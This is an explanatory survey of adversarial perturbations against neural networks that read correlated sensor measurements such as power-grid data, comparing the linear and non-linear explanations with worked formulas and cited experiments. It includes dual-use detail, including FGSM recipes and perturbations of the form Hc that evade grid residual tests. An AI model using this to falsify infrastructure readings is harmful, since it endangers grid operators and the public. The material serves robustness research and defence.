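# Adversarial vulnerability of neural networks trained on many correlated sensor measurements

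## Correlated measurements and adversarial perturbations

Many neural networks take their input from measuring instruments. A network in a power grid's control room may read voltages, currents and power flows from hundreds of points at once and classify the grid as safe or unsafe. A network in a hospital may turn the voltages on a belt of electrodes into a picture of a patient's lungs. Each continuous quantity a network reads is a channel of its input. Like better-known networks that classify photographs, these networks can fail when somebody adds an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to the input chosen to make the output wrong.

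Researchers have studied adversarial perturbations for more than a decade, mostly with images. In instrument data, unlike in images, physical laws relate the channels to one another. For instance, the flow on a power line follows from the voltages at its two ends. If a meter reports a very different flow, either the meter is broken or somebody has tampered with it.

### Why the channels are correlated

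Engineers commonly describe a set of measurements with the linear model

z = Hx + e.

Here z is the list of m measurements, and x is the list of n state variables, the few underlying quantities that determine all the measurements. The m × n matrix H gives the response of each measurement to each state variable, and e is measurement noise. In a power grid, the state variables are the voltage magnitude and phase angle at every bus (a node where lines, generators and loads meet).

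In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) simulate the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard test grid, with 72 measurements and 27 state variables. The ratio of measurements to state variables, m/n, is called the redundancy and is about 2.7 here. Their larger simulation, of the IEEE 118-bus system, has 700 measurements and 235 state variables, a redundancy of about 3. Operators want the extra measurements because they make it possible to average out noise and run a residual test, which raises an alarm when the measurements disagree by more than noise would explain.

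The linear model is an approximation. Under full alternating-current physics, power depends on products of voltages and on sines and cosines of angle differences, so the map from state to measurements is nonlinear, and H holds the slopes of that map at the current operating point. In both models, 27 state variables determine all 72 measurements. Without noise, the possible measurement vectors therefore form a 27-dimensional surface in a 72-dimensional space, called the data manifold. At each point on the manifold there are 45 independent off-manifold directions, and a step in any of them breaks the physical relations between channels.

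Electrical impedance tomography is a second case. An operator attaches electrodes to the surface of a body, injects small currents in several patterns and records the voltage on every electrode for each pattern. With K patterns and L electrodes, the network receives K × L voltages, all of which depend on the same unknown distribution of electrical conductivity inside the body. *Deep Learning Based Reconstruction Methods for Electrical Impedance Tomography* (Denker, Margotti et al., 2025) compares methods using a model in which the voltages for each pattern must also sum to zero, so any one voltage can be calculated from the others.

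Recovering the conductivity from the voltages is a severely ill-posed problem, so a little noise in the data can produce a large error in the reconstruction. Conversely, some large changes inside the body barely affect the voltages at the electrodes. A direction in which the data barely vary can therefore still be physically possible.

Principal component analysis finds such directions from data alone. Practitioners usually first standardise each channel by subtracting its mean over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a channel in megawatts would dominate one whose values stay close to 1. They then compute the covariance matrix, an m × m table whose entry for channels i and j measures how much the two vary together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal components. Each is a weighted combination of channels, no two are correlated over the training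 data, and the eigenvalue of each is its variance.

For the linear model, with noise that is independent of the state, the covariance of the unstandardised measurements is

Cov(z) = H Σ Hᵀ + R,

where Σ is the covariance of the state and R that of the noise. The first term has rank n at most. On a grid with 72 measurements and 27 state variables, it contributes nothing in at least 45 directions, and all the variation there is noise.

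Two voltage sensors on the same bus illustrate the effect. Suppose the true voltage varies with a standard deviation of 1 per cent of its nominal value, and each sensor adds an independent error of 0.05 per cent. The sum of the two readings counts the voltage twice, so it varies by about 2 per cent. The difference cancels the voltage and leaves only the two errors, which together vary by about 0.07 per cent. The sum is a high-variance component, and the difference is a low-variance direction with a spread nearly thirty times smaller. Standardising the two channels does not help, because it equalises their individual spreads but not those of their sum and difference. A shift that is very small relative to either sensor's normal variation can therefore be very large relative to the normal variation of their difference.

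In real operation, a power system's states vary along fewer dimensions than there are state variables, because loads rise and fall in patterns. In the 14-bus simulation of Hoque and colleagues, five principal components accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variance in the state, or six when every bus followed its own load cycle. These figures presumably describe the noise-free states. When states are estimated from noisy measurements, reaching 99.9 per cent takes 20 of the 27 components, because noise adds a little variance in every direction.

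### Perturbations, budgets and attackers

A perturbation δ changes the original input z into z′ = z + δ. The size of δ needs a limit, since anyone can change a network's output by replacing the whole input. This limit, the perturbation budget epsilon (ε), means little without a norm and a unit.

Most of the literature measures perturbations with one of two norms. The largest-change norm, also written L∞, is the size of the biggest change to any single channel. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) point out in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* that a bound of ε on this norm has a natural interpretation, which is that every input may vary by at most ε. The Euclidean norm, L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so one large change can use as much of the budget as many small ones. The two budgets are not interchangeable, because an attacker who changes all 72 channels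 of the 14-bus example by ε stays within a largest-change budget of ε but makes a Euclidean change of about 8.5ε.

The size of a perturbation can be limited in physical or statistical units. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *QSTAformer*, test a network that judges whether grid voltages will recover in the seconds after a fault. They allow changes of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05 per unit (fractions of nominal voltage) in the voltage channels, and describe these budgets as within the error permitted by the instrument standard IEEE C37.118. This is more plausible for the smallest budget than for the largest, because the standard's best-known limit is a total error of 1 per cent under steady conditions. Errors in separate sensors are also largely independent, whereas an attacker coordinates changes across channels, so each change can be plausible on its own even if noise would practically never produce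 the combination.

Alternatively, the budget can be stated in units of each channel's standard deviation over the training data, which makes channels with different physical units comparable. This does not show how large the perturbation is along a low-variance direction, where it should be compared with the spread of the data along that direction.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and usually computes the perturbation from its gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and tries it on the target, hoping that models trained for the same task share weaknesses. In a query-based attack, the attacker needs no model and instead submits inputs to the target, observes the outputs and adjusts the inputs. Li and colleagues exclude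 attackers who can only make queries, reasoning that large numbers of queries are costly and easy to notice in critical infrastructure.

Hoque and colleagues compared several of these attacks in one experiment. Their detector is a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) rather than a neural network, but the same categories of attack apply. It sorts half-second windows of grid data into normal operation and five kinds of attack. On unperturbed data it reached a macro-F1 (an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight) of 0.96. The attackers could change each electrical feature by up to a tenth of its standard deviation. Random search with queries lowered the score to 0.79, and perturbations transferred from a small neural network lowered it to 0.80. An adaptive attacker, who queried the deployed detector and adjusted to its decision boundary, lowered it to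 0.67. That drop is nearly twice the one from the transferred attack, so testing only the transferred attack would have made the detector look considerably more robust than it was. The attackers edited features without regard for physics, so the scores are worst-case estimates for changes of this size, and an intruder on a real grid might not be able to achieve them.

### What counts as an error

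We have not yet defined "wrong output", and the definition matters for physical data. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identifies three definitions in use. Let f be the model and c(z) the true label of z.

- Prediction change: f(z′) ≠ f(z). The output on the perturbed input differs from the output on the original.
- Error region: f(z′) ≠ c(z′). The model misreads the perturbed input relative to that input's own true label.
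- Corrupted instance: f(z′) ≠ c(z). The output on the perturbed input differs from the true label of the original.

The choice of definition rarely matters for photographs. A picture of a cat with imperceptible changes is still a picture of a cat, so c(z′) = c(z), and an accurate model classifies the original correctly. The definitions coincide under these two conditions, and Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues consider them nearly equivalent in practice (*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, 2026).

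The three definitions can give different results when altering an input can change its true label. A perfect model has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, but it can have many under the other two because its answer changes whenever the true label does. A model can also be only a few alterations from an error even when its answer is hard to change. Diochnos and colleagues analyse rules that answer yes only if every feature on some list is present. Suppose the true rule lists 4 features and the learned rule lists 100, including those 4. By their formulas, changing the learned rule's answer on a random input takes about 50 alterations on average, which suggests great robustness. But at most five alterations are enough to reach an input on which the learned rule is wrong, because adding the few missing features on the true list changes the correct answer to yes while the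 learned rule still answers no.

Both kinds occur in power grids. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis study networks that classify a grid's operating points as safe or unsafe. Near the boundary, a small change in generation can make a safe grid unsafe, so the network's output should change too. They therefore compute the true classification of each perturbed point before counting it as an adversarial example.

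*Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (Parker, 2026) examines a network that predicts the voltages and power flows of the 14-bus grid, and compares its predictions at every perturbed input with the solution of the physical equations. Parker searched for the smallest change to a training input that would bring the true voltage to 0.90 per unit or less while the network still predicted a voltage at or above the lower limit of 0.94. In one case, changing the voltage at a single bus by 0.04 per unit was enough. The search succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts, and most of the successes altered two inputs or fewer. A test for changed predictions could miss such failures because the network still predicts an acceptable voltage.

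The linear measurement model shows how a perturbation can describe a new state. If δ = Hc for some list c of n numbers, then

z + Hc = H(x + c) + e.

The altered measurements are exactly those the grid would have produced in state x + c with the same noise. The perturbation is physically consistent, so a residual test cannot detect it.

The right definition depends on whether the grid's state has changed or only its readings. If the grid has moved to x + c, the error-region definition applies. If the grid is still in state x and an intruder has falsified the readings, the operator cares about the label of x, and the corrupted-instance definition describes the harm. That definition is a harsh standard for the model, because a network that gives the falsified measurements the correct label for x + c counts as wrong, even though no network could do better from those measurements alone. Attack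 detectors are simpler, because their label is whether somebody has tampered with the data, and further tampering does not change it.

### Worst cases, noise and faults

Most trained networks tolerate ordinary sensor noise, largely for a geometric reason that Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) made precise in *Robustness of classifiers*. Suppose that a classifier's output changes at a flat boundary, and that the nearest point on this boundary is at Euclidean distance r from the input. The worst-case perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary and has length r. A random direction in d dimensions is almost parallel to the boundary, so only about 1/√d of a random perturbation's length is perpendicular to it. Random noise must therefore be roughly √d times as large as the worst-case perturbation to have the same effect. Fawzi et al. proved that this result also holds for mildly curved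 boundaries, and found that it was a good description of the image networks they tested.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports that a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs is at least 15 times as robust to random noise as to adversarial perturbations. This ratio grows with √d, where d is the number of inputs. For the 72 channels of the 14-bus grid, √d is only about 8.5, so a network on such a grid has less of this protection against random noise than an image classifier. According to Fawzi and colleagues, an attacker restricted to a random subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions can still find an adversarial perturbation about ten times the minimum length.

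Sensor faults are less random than noise. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg et al., 2026) simulates common faults in the inputs to models that predict future readings. A drifting sensor acquires a constant offset of up to 0.75 standard deviations, a spike adds up to 7.5 standard deviations for one time step, and other sensors lose amplitude, stick at their last value or drop out. Up to half of the continuous channels can drift or spike at once. These disturbances are far larger than the tenth of a standard deviation in the attack experiment described above. But a sensor drifts in the same way whatever model uses its readings, so the direction of the offset is unrelated to the model's weaknesses, and much of the offset usually has little effect on the model's output. The benchmark excludes adversarial attacks because an attacker constructs the perturbation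 against a particular model's objective, which no fixed fault mechanism does.

Models often tolerate sensor faults, but not always. When the models predicted all seven channels of an electricity transformer 96 hours ahead, the worst fault raised their mean squared error by 6 to 45 per cent. When they predicted only the oil temperature, 6 hours ahead, the worst fault multiplied the error by between 5.6 and 7.5. A model that relies heavily on a few channels can fail without an adversary. Passing every fault test doesn't rule out adversarial vulnerability, because a tiny perturbation spread across many channels in a particular direction may still change the output.

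Researchers have proposed several general theories of why such directions exist. The proposed causes include networks being too linear, networks being too non-linear, the large number of inputs, directions in which the data hardly vary, and directions absent from the data. The evidence comes mostly from images, and even there the question is unsettled. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes violate assumptions behind much of the high-dimensional theory, and they leave the cause open. Instrument data have fewer channels than images, known equations link those channels, and a perturbation can change the correct label. It is unclear whether theories built mostly on images explain the failures of models that use such data.

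## The linear and the non-linear explanation

The two oldest theories of adversarial examples differ on the shape of the function a network computes. According to the non-linear explanation, the function is extremely irregular, with small regions of wrong answers scattered among the right ones. The function is too smooth and simple according to the linear explanation, so a small change to the input in the right direction moves the output steadily until the answer flips.

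### Rare pockets

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered that accurate image classifiers misclassify images that look identical to ones they classify correctly. They suggested that these errors lie in "pockets" of the input space that training and test images practically never fall into. To explain why a search nevertheless finds an error near almost every image, they compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number even though a number picked at random is almost never rational.

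The comparison with the rational numbers can't be exact, because a pocket has volume and the set of rational numbers has none. An ordinary network's class scores are continuous, so if the wrong class has the higher score at some point, it also has the higher score in a small ball around that point. A function with tiny pockets next to nearly every input would still have to bend very sharply, and researchers came to associate the idea of pockets with the claim that deep networks are too non-linear.

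Two of the original findings already fitted this claim badly. Softmax regression, a linear model that computes one score per class, also had adversarial examples. The same perturbed image also often fooled networks with different architectures or different training data, which would be unlikely if each network had its own accidental pockets. The weakness of linear models was already known. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces it back to 2004, when researchers fooled linear spam filters by editing the text of e-mails, though without trying to keep the edits minimal.

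### The linear argument

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that non-linearity was unnecessary to explain the phenomenon. Consider a linear model with one output,

F(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b.

An attacker may change each channel by at most ε. A perturbation δ moves the output by the sum of the terms wᵢδᵢ. Each term is largest when the attacker uses the whole budget on that channel and gives the change the same sign as the weight, which makes the term ε|wᵢ|. The largest possible change in the output is therefore

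ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose a model reads 128 standardised channels, every weight has size 0.1, and ε is 0.05 standard-deviation units. Changing one channel by ε moves the output by 0.005. Changing all 128 by ε, with signs that match the weights, moves it by 128 × 0.005 = 0.64. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is √128 × 0.005, or about 0.057. The aligned change is larger by a factor of √128, about 11.3. Even a change half as large as the aligned one, 0.32, is more than five standard deviations from the mean for random signs, so an operator could watch random errors of this size for years without seeing the output move that far.

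The factor is √n only when all the weights are the same size. In a model that puts nearly all its weight on one channel, an aligned change affects the output hardly more than a random one, and a fault in that sensor does almost as much damage as an attack.

A shift of 0.64 can change the decision only if the output is within 0.64 of the decision threshold. If a positive F means "safe" and F is 0.5 for the current readings, the attacker needs a budget of 0.5/12.8, or about 0.039. In general, the smallest sufficient budget is |F(z)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Multiplying all the weights and the constant b by ten leaves this budget unchanged, so large weights alone do not make a classifier vulnerable. The sum of the absolute weights grows in proportion to the number of channels only if the average absolute weight does not shrink as channels are added.

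A neural network has no single list of weights, but its gradient g plays the same role close to a given input:

F(z + δ) ≈ F(z) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ.

Goodfellow and colleagues applied this approximation to the loss J, the quantity that training reduces, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The perturbation that raises the approximate loss most is

δ = ε sign(∇J),

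where ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and the sign function replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is zero). This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It takes a single gradient computation. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, it finds the worst perturbation within the budget exactly. For a deep network it works only as well as the approximation does.

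### Evidence for the linear explanation

Linear models also fail, as they should if linearity is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. Its error rate was 1.6 per cent on the original images and 99 per cent after FGSM with a budget of 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. With all ten digits and the same budget, softmax regression misclassified 99.9 per cent of the perturbed images, and a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4 per cent.

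A perturbation of a quarter of the full range is large. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it on the grounds that an MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits. The same change to a voltage reading would alter its meaning. These error rates therefore don't indicate how a small perturbation budget would affect a sensor model, though they do show that a model can be vulnerable without being irregular.

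The same authors also traced the ten class scores of a maxout network as they moved one image along its attack direction. The scores followed long straight segments with a few bends, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. If adversarial examples lay only in tiny pockets, the errors would have appeared and disappeared as ε changed. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* describes a similar plot for a picture of a car, with the perturbation scaled from −10 to 10, and notes that the scores behave linearly far from the data. This does not establish how they behave in the first small step away from the data, where most attacks take place.

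A more direct test uses a model that is not built from linear parts. A radial basis function (RBF) network compares the input with stored templates and responds more weakly as the input moves away from them in any direction. Under the same attack, a shallow RBF network still misclassified 55.4 per cent of the digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on clean images. An operator could have discarded nearly all of these answers as unreliable. However, when Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models with enough of this kind of non-linearity to resist attack, the models fitted even their training data poorly.

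The linear view can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If networks trained on the same data all learn something close to the same linear classifier, they should be vulnerable in the same directions and even make the same mistakes. On attacked images that both models got wrong, softmax regression predicted the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6 per cent of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3 per cent of the time. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1 per cent of the images perturbed to fool it, although averaging should have largely removed errors peculiar to each network.

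The pocket hypothesis is still right that adversarial examples are improbable as data, but they are not scarce in the input space. Networks make confident errors across enormous regions that contain no training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a maxout network, it assigned more than 50 per cent probability to some digit for 98.35 per cent of the noise images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the set of small colour images that a standard network assigns to one class with over 90 per cent confidence. By one measure, this set extended over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of a class occupied about 10.

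### Counting linear pieces

Most of this evidence concerns what happens when attacks succeed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) instead examines the network's function between an image and its adversarial counterpart.

The method relies on a property of networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. As long as no unit switches between these two modes, the network is exactly linear, apart from a constant. The input space therefore divides into regions within which the gradient is constant.

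A straight line through the input space crosses a finite number of pieces, and the crossing points can be calculated. Along the line, the input to each unit in the first layer changes at a constant rate. If one unit's input goes from −1 to 2, the unit switches on a third of the way along. If another unit's input goes from 4 to −2, that unit switches off two thirds of the way along. These two units cut the line into three pieces. Within each piece, the inputs to the second layer also change at a constant rate, so the same calculation finds the next set of cuts, and it can be repeated for each later layer.

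Sotoudeh and Thakur drew lines from test images to FGSM-perturbed versions that the network misclassified, and compared them with lines to randomly perturbed versions at the same distance. They took the linear explanation to require that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on the same linear piece. However, the lines crossed many pieces, and the attack line usually crossed more than the random one, by a median factor of 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For about a quarter of the MNIST images, the attack line crossed no more pieces than the random one.

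Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the linear explanation does not need exact linearity, because a network with many pieces could still have nearly the same slope in each. So they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in the pieces along the way, and found an average difference of over 250 per cent. They concluded that the tangent plane, the flat surface that the gradient defines, describes the function poorly in this region, and that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption.

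### Two claims about linearity

The results refute one claim that people make under the name of linearity, but not the other. The refuted claim is that the network is exactly linear between the original input and the adversarial one. The second claim is that the gradient at the original input predicts the damage well enough to find a successful attack. For the networks considered here, the actual change in an output is

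F(z + δ) − F(z) = ∫₀¹ ∇F(z + tδ) · δ dt,

which is the average slope along the line from z to z + δ. Only the component of the gradient that points along the attack enters this formula. The gradient can change enormously in other directions without affecting the damage, and a comparison of whole gradients counts those changes as errors. Besides, every attack line in Sotoudeh and Thakur's sample ended in a misclassification. In each of these cases the first gradient led to a successful attack, however much it changed on the way.

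In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far the gradient's predictions hold for image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. They moved each image by increasing amounts in a fixed direction and compared the actual change in the features with the linear prediction. Their "departure scale" is the smallest perturbation size at which the change differs from the prediction, in magnitude or direction, by more than a set tolerance.

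In random directions, the linear predictions became wrong by more than 10 per cent at a median perturbation of between 0.05 and 0.31 gray levels, depending on which of seven encoders was tested. One gray level is the smallest possible change in an 8-bit pixel. In the direction of greatest sensitivity, the predictions failed at even smaller perturbations, below 0.1 gray levels for at least 90 per cent of the images. Beyond that point, the features typically moved less than predicted.

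These figures rule out near-exact linearity over the usual perturbation budgets. But the linear prediction for the most sensitive direction was about 130 to 220 times the prediction for a random one, so an encoder's response can be well below that prediction and still far exceed its response to noise. In the best-known FGSM example, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled the image classifier GoogLeNet by changing each pixel by roughly one gray level. If GoogLeNet resembled the encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured, the attack succeeded with a perturbation well outside the range in which the gradient is accurate.

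Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, put the two contributions into one inequality. Let γ be the largest gap, for any perturbation within the budget, between the actual loss and the loss that the gradient predicts. Then for every allowed δ,

|J(z + δ) − J(z)| ≤ |δ · ∇J(z)| + γ.

The first term on the right is at most ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is the linear explanation's formula. The second term contains the non-linear effects. A network is certain to be robust if both terms are small compared with the change in loss needed to flip its answer. Either a steep slope or a sharp bend in the loss can make the network vulnerable.

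Making a network more non-linear is therefore a questionable defense. Qin and colleagues measured γ in adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. It was around 10 when the attack used in training took only one or two gradient steps, and around 0.1 when the attack took four or more. Training against weak attacks can cause gradient obfuscation, in which the loss surface becomes so convoluted that gradients no longer lead to the adversarial examples, although these still exist and stronger attacks find them. The RBF result also calls for caution, because Goodfellow and colleagues attacked that network with a single step.

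Robust networks are mostly more linear than ordinary ones, the opposite of what we would expect if linearity itself were the flaw. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that two kinds of robust training reduced an image network's deviation from local linearity by about two orders of magnitude, averaged over 10,000 images. Sotoudeh and Thakur found about three times as many linear pieces in ordinary networks as in ones trained with DiffAI, a method based on provable bounds. Their results for standard adversarial training are mixed. The ordinary network had about one and a half times as many pieces as the adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10, but slightly fewer on MNIST.

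A nearly linear network is easier to fool when its slopes are steeper. The linear explanation describes how an attacker can exploit steep slopes but not why training would produce them. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) similarly holds that linearity enables gradient-based attacks, but that the vulnerability depends on which directions are sensitive. Linear classifiers do not always have adversarial examples, and one rival theory, boundary tilting, attributes the difference to the angle between the decision boundary and the data.

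### Controlled tests of causes

Another way to test a proposed cause is to alter it and see whether robustness changes. Li, Fan and colleagues did this for several causes in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020). They used only FGSM, a weak attack, because a strong one might have obscured the differences between models.

To vary linearity, they trained small MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The accuracy curves under attack crossed repeatedly, so the accuracy result was inconclusive. However, the networks' confidence in their wrong answers differed clearly and consistently across levels of weight decay.

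One would expect roughly this result even if linearity fully explained adversarial vulnerability, because weight decay makes weights smaller without making the network less linear. In a ReLU network without constant terms, halving every weight multiplies all the class scores by the same factor, which makes the network less confident but changes none of its classifications. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the scale of the scores than about linearity.

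Next they removed the requirement that the class probabilities add up to 1. This requirement forces a network that has ruled out one class to favour another. Without it, confidence under attack fell, and accuracy held up better than in the standard network for budgets below about 0.1 but worse for larger ones.

The largest improvement came from replacing the final linear layer with one that measures similarity to stored patterns, much like an RBF network, and also dropping the sum-to-one requirement. Accuracy under strong perturbations levelled off well above that of the standard networks, and confidence fell as the attack grew. Li, Fan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the combination of the two changes. But the new layer also makes the function more curved, so some of the apparent robustness may be gradient obfuscation, which researchers cannot distinguish from real robustness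 using a one-step attack.

Three further experiments concerned the data and the task rather than the form of the network:

- On CIFAR-10 they removed the training images that ten shallow classifiers had all consistently misclassified. A deeper network trained without these images was more accurate under attack, and slightly less accurate on clean images, than one trained on everything. They also trained a control network after removing the same number of images at random.
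- On MNIST they trained networks to distinguish between two and ten digits. Robustness fell as the number of digits rose, even when the total number of training images stayed at 10,000.
- They built three tasks with 11 classes each and trained the same architecture on all of them. The classes were photo-editing styles, ordinary ImageNet categories, and noise images from separate bands of brightness. Networks were least robust on the styles, where images of different classes can be closer together than images of the same class, and most robust on the bands, where the classes are far apart. Making the bands overlap reduced robustness.

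The last experiment is the most convincing, because it varied the suspected cause in both directions. Li, Fan and colleagues point out that tests of defences usually show only that robustness improves when a supposed cause is reduced, not that it worsens when the cause is increased. The result is also the most relevant to instruments. The safe and unsafe operating points of a power grid meet at a limit with no gap between them, so some inputs will always be close to the other class, whatever the neural network's shape.

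### What the explanations predict for a sensor model

For some sensor tasks, a linear function is the right answer. If the measurements follow z = Hx + e and both the state x and the noise e are Gaussian, the best estimate of the state is a linear function of the measurements, plus a constant. A network that learned this task perfectly would be linear. Blaming linearity for its errors would make little sense, although the sum of its absolute weights would still determine how far an attacker could push the estimate.

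An engineer can check several predictions of the linear explanation. A linear or logistic regression on the same channels should be vulnerable to perturbations of a similar size. The damage should grow in proportion to ε. An attack with many gradient steps should do little better than a single-step attack, because a single step is optimal on a linear function. A pattern of perturbation signs that works at one operating point of the plant should also work at many others, since it depends more on the model's weights than on the particular reading.

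If small pockets of input space caused the errors, linear regression would be safe, a small increase in ε could undo an error, and a perturbation computed for one reading would be useless for the next. The fresh noise in each reading would also tend to move an input out of its pocket before the attacker could use it. Under the linear explanation, noise hardly interferes with the attack because its effects on the output largely cancel across the channels.

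Real models may well fall between the two, and a single result can settle little. The attack transferred from a neural network to Hoque and colleagues' random forest suggests that two very different models were weak in some of the same directions, since a forest's output is constant almost everywhere and has no useful gradient. But random search worked about as well, so the neural network's gradients may have contributed little.

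### Comparing the predicted and the actual change

Anyone with a trained differentiable model and its test data can check how well the gradient predicts the effect of an adversarial perturbation. For a classifier, F is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The scores are best taken before the network converts them to probabilities, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1 and would make the model look more non-linear than it is. For a model that estimates a quantity, F is the estimate.

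1. Standardise the channels, choose a correctly classified input z and compute the gradient g of F at z.
2. For a series of budgets, for instance from 0.001 to 0.5 standard-deviation units, form z′ = z − ε sign(g).
3. Calculate the predicted fall in F, which is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), and the actual fall, F(z) − F(z′).
4. Plot the ratio of the actual fall to the predicted one against ε, and mark the budget at which the class changes.
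5. Repeat this for a few hundred inputs. At the same budgets, also try random signs and an attack with many gradient steps.

If the ratio stays near 1 until the class changes, the linear account is accurate for this model where it matters. If the ratio drifts away from 1 but the attack still succeeds at a modest budget, the gradient gives a harmful direction but not an accurate estimate of the size of the effect. For example, if the margin is 0.5 and the absolute gradient entries sum to 12.8, the class should change at a budget of about 0.039. If it actually changes at 0.06, the linear attack still works, but the margin has fallen by 0.5 instead of the predicted 0.77, a ratio of 0.65, so the function is clearly not linear.

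A ratio near or below zero is worrying on inputs where the multi-step attack succeeds. On those inputs, the gradient at the starting point is misleading, and the model would have appeared robust if tested only with FGSM.

*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) summarizes a similar comparison for image networks as the sum of squared gaps between the measured score and a linear prediction as the FGSM budget grows. The full curve is more informative because, unlike the sum, it shows whether a model reacts less or more than predicted. At very small budgets, rounding errors can exceed the difference between two nearly equal outputs, so calculating in double precision helps.

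The random signs provide a baseline. For a linear function, their typical effect is ε times the Euclidean length of the gradient. Dividing the aligned effect by this baseline gives a ratio between 1 and √n, which is near √n when the sensitivity is spread over all the channels and near 1 when a few channels dominate. Another useful test applies the signs from one input to all the others. If the same pattern lowers the margin at most operating points, an attacker would not need to see the current readings to choose a harmful direction.

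## Whether a large number of inputs is enough

A large number of inputs is not always enough to make a network vulnerable. Many researchers have suspected that it is, because an attacker who may change every channel a little then has more channels to change. In a linear model, the damage grows with the number of channels only if the individual weights do not shrink fast enough to compensate. How fast they shrink depends first on the network's random starting weights and then on what it learns from the data.

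### Networks before training

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out how the starting weights affect vulnerability. Engineers usually draw the weights of a neuron that reads d channels at random with a variance of 1/d, so that its output has about the same spread however many channels it reads. A typical weight then has size 1/√d, and the d absolute weights add up to roughly d × 1/√d = √d. An attacker who may change each channel by ε can therefore move the output by about ε√d. Goodfellow and colleagues, who did not allow for weights shrinking as d grows, had predicted growth in proportion to d. By the square-root rule, a network that reads the 700 measurements of the 118-bus grid starts out about three times as sensitive as one that reads the 72 measurements of the 14-bus grid.

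The rule also holds for Euclidean budgets if they are scaled to match. Changing each of d channels by ε makes a Euclidean change of ε√d, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues let the Euclidean budget grow as √d when they compare networks of different sizes. With a fixed Euclidean budget, the damage at initialisation would not grow with d.

In a deep network, the gradient of the output with respect to one channel is a sum over all the paths from that channel to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if any ReLU on it is off. A wider or deeper network has more paths, but the expected square of each path's contribution falls as fast as the number of paths rises, because standard initialisation gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron, and each ReLU is off about half the time. The Euclidean length of the gradient over all channels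 therefore depends on neither the architecture nor the number of inputs. If this length is spread evenly over d channels, each entry is about 1/√d in size, and their absolute values again add up to about √d.

The proof assumes that the weights have mean zero, are independent between layers and are uncorrelated within each neuron. It also assumes that a ReLU is off half the time whatever the weights, and that every channel connects to the output in statistically the same way. Freshly initialised fully connected networks meet these conditions almost exactly, and convolutional networks nearly do. The proof does not cover networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers. Starting with much smaller weights would reduce the gradient, but the signal would shrink towards zero in a deep network and training would fail.

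A large gradient does not prove that an attack will succeed, since the gradient might change direction after a tiny step. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, ruled out this problem for random convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position of an image or time series. They proved that, for an input with no entry larger than 1, a single gradient step reverses the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95. The Euclidean length of this step stays below a constant regardless of the number of inputs, d, while the length of a typical input grows as √d.

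The core of the proof is short. With high probability, the output at the original input is at most some constant a in size, the gradient there has a length of at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C. The slope therefore stays at or above 2C/3 over that distance. Following the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers the output by at least

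(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3,

which is more than a, so a positive output becomes negative. A more technical version of the argument covers a single straight step.

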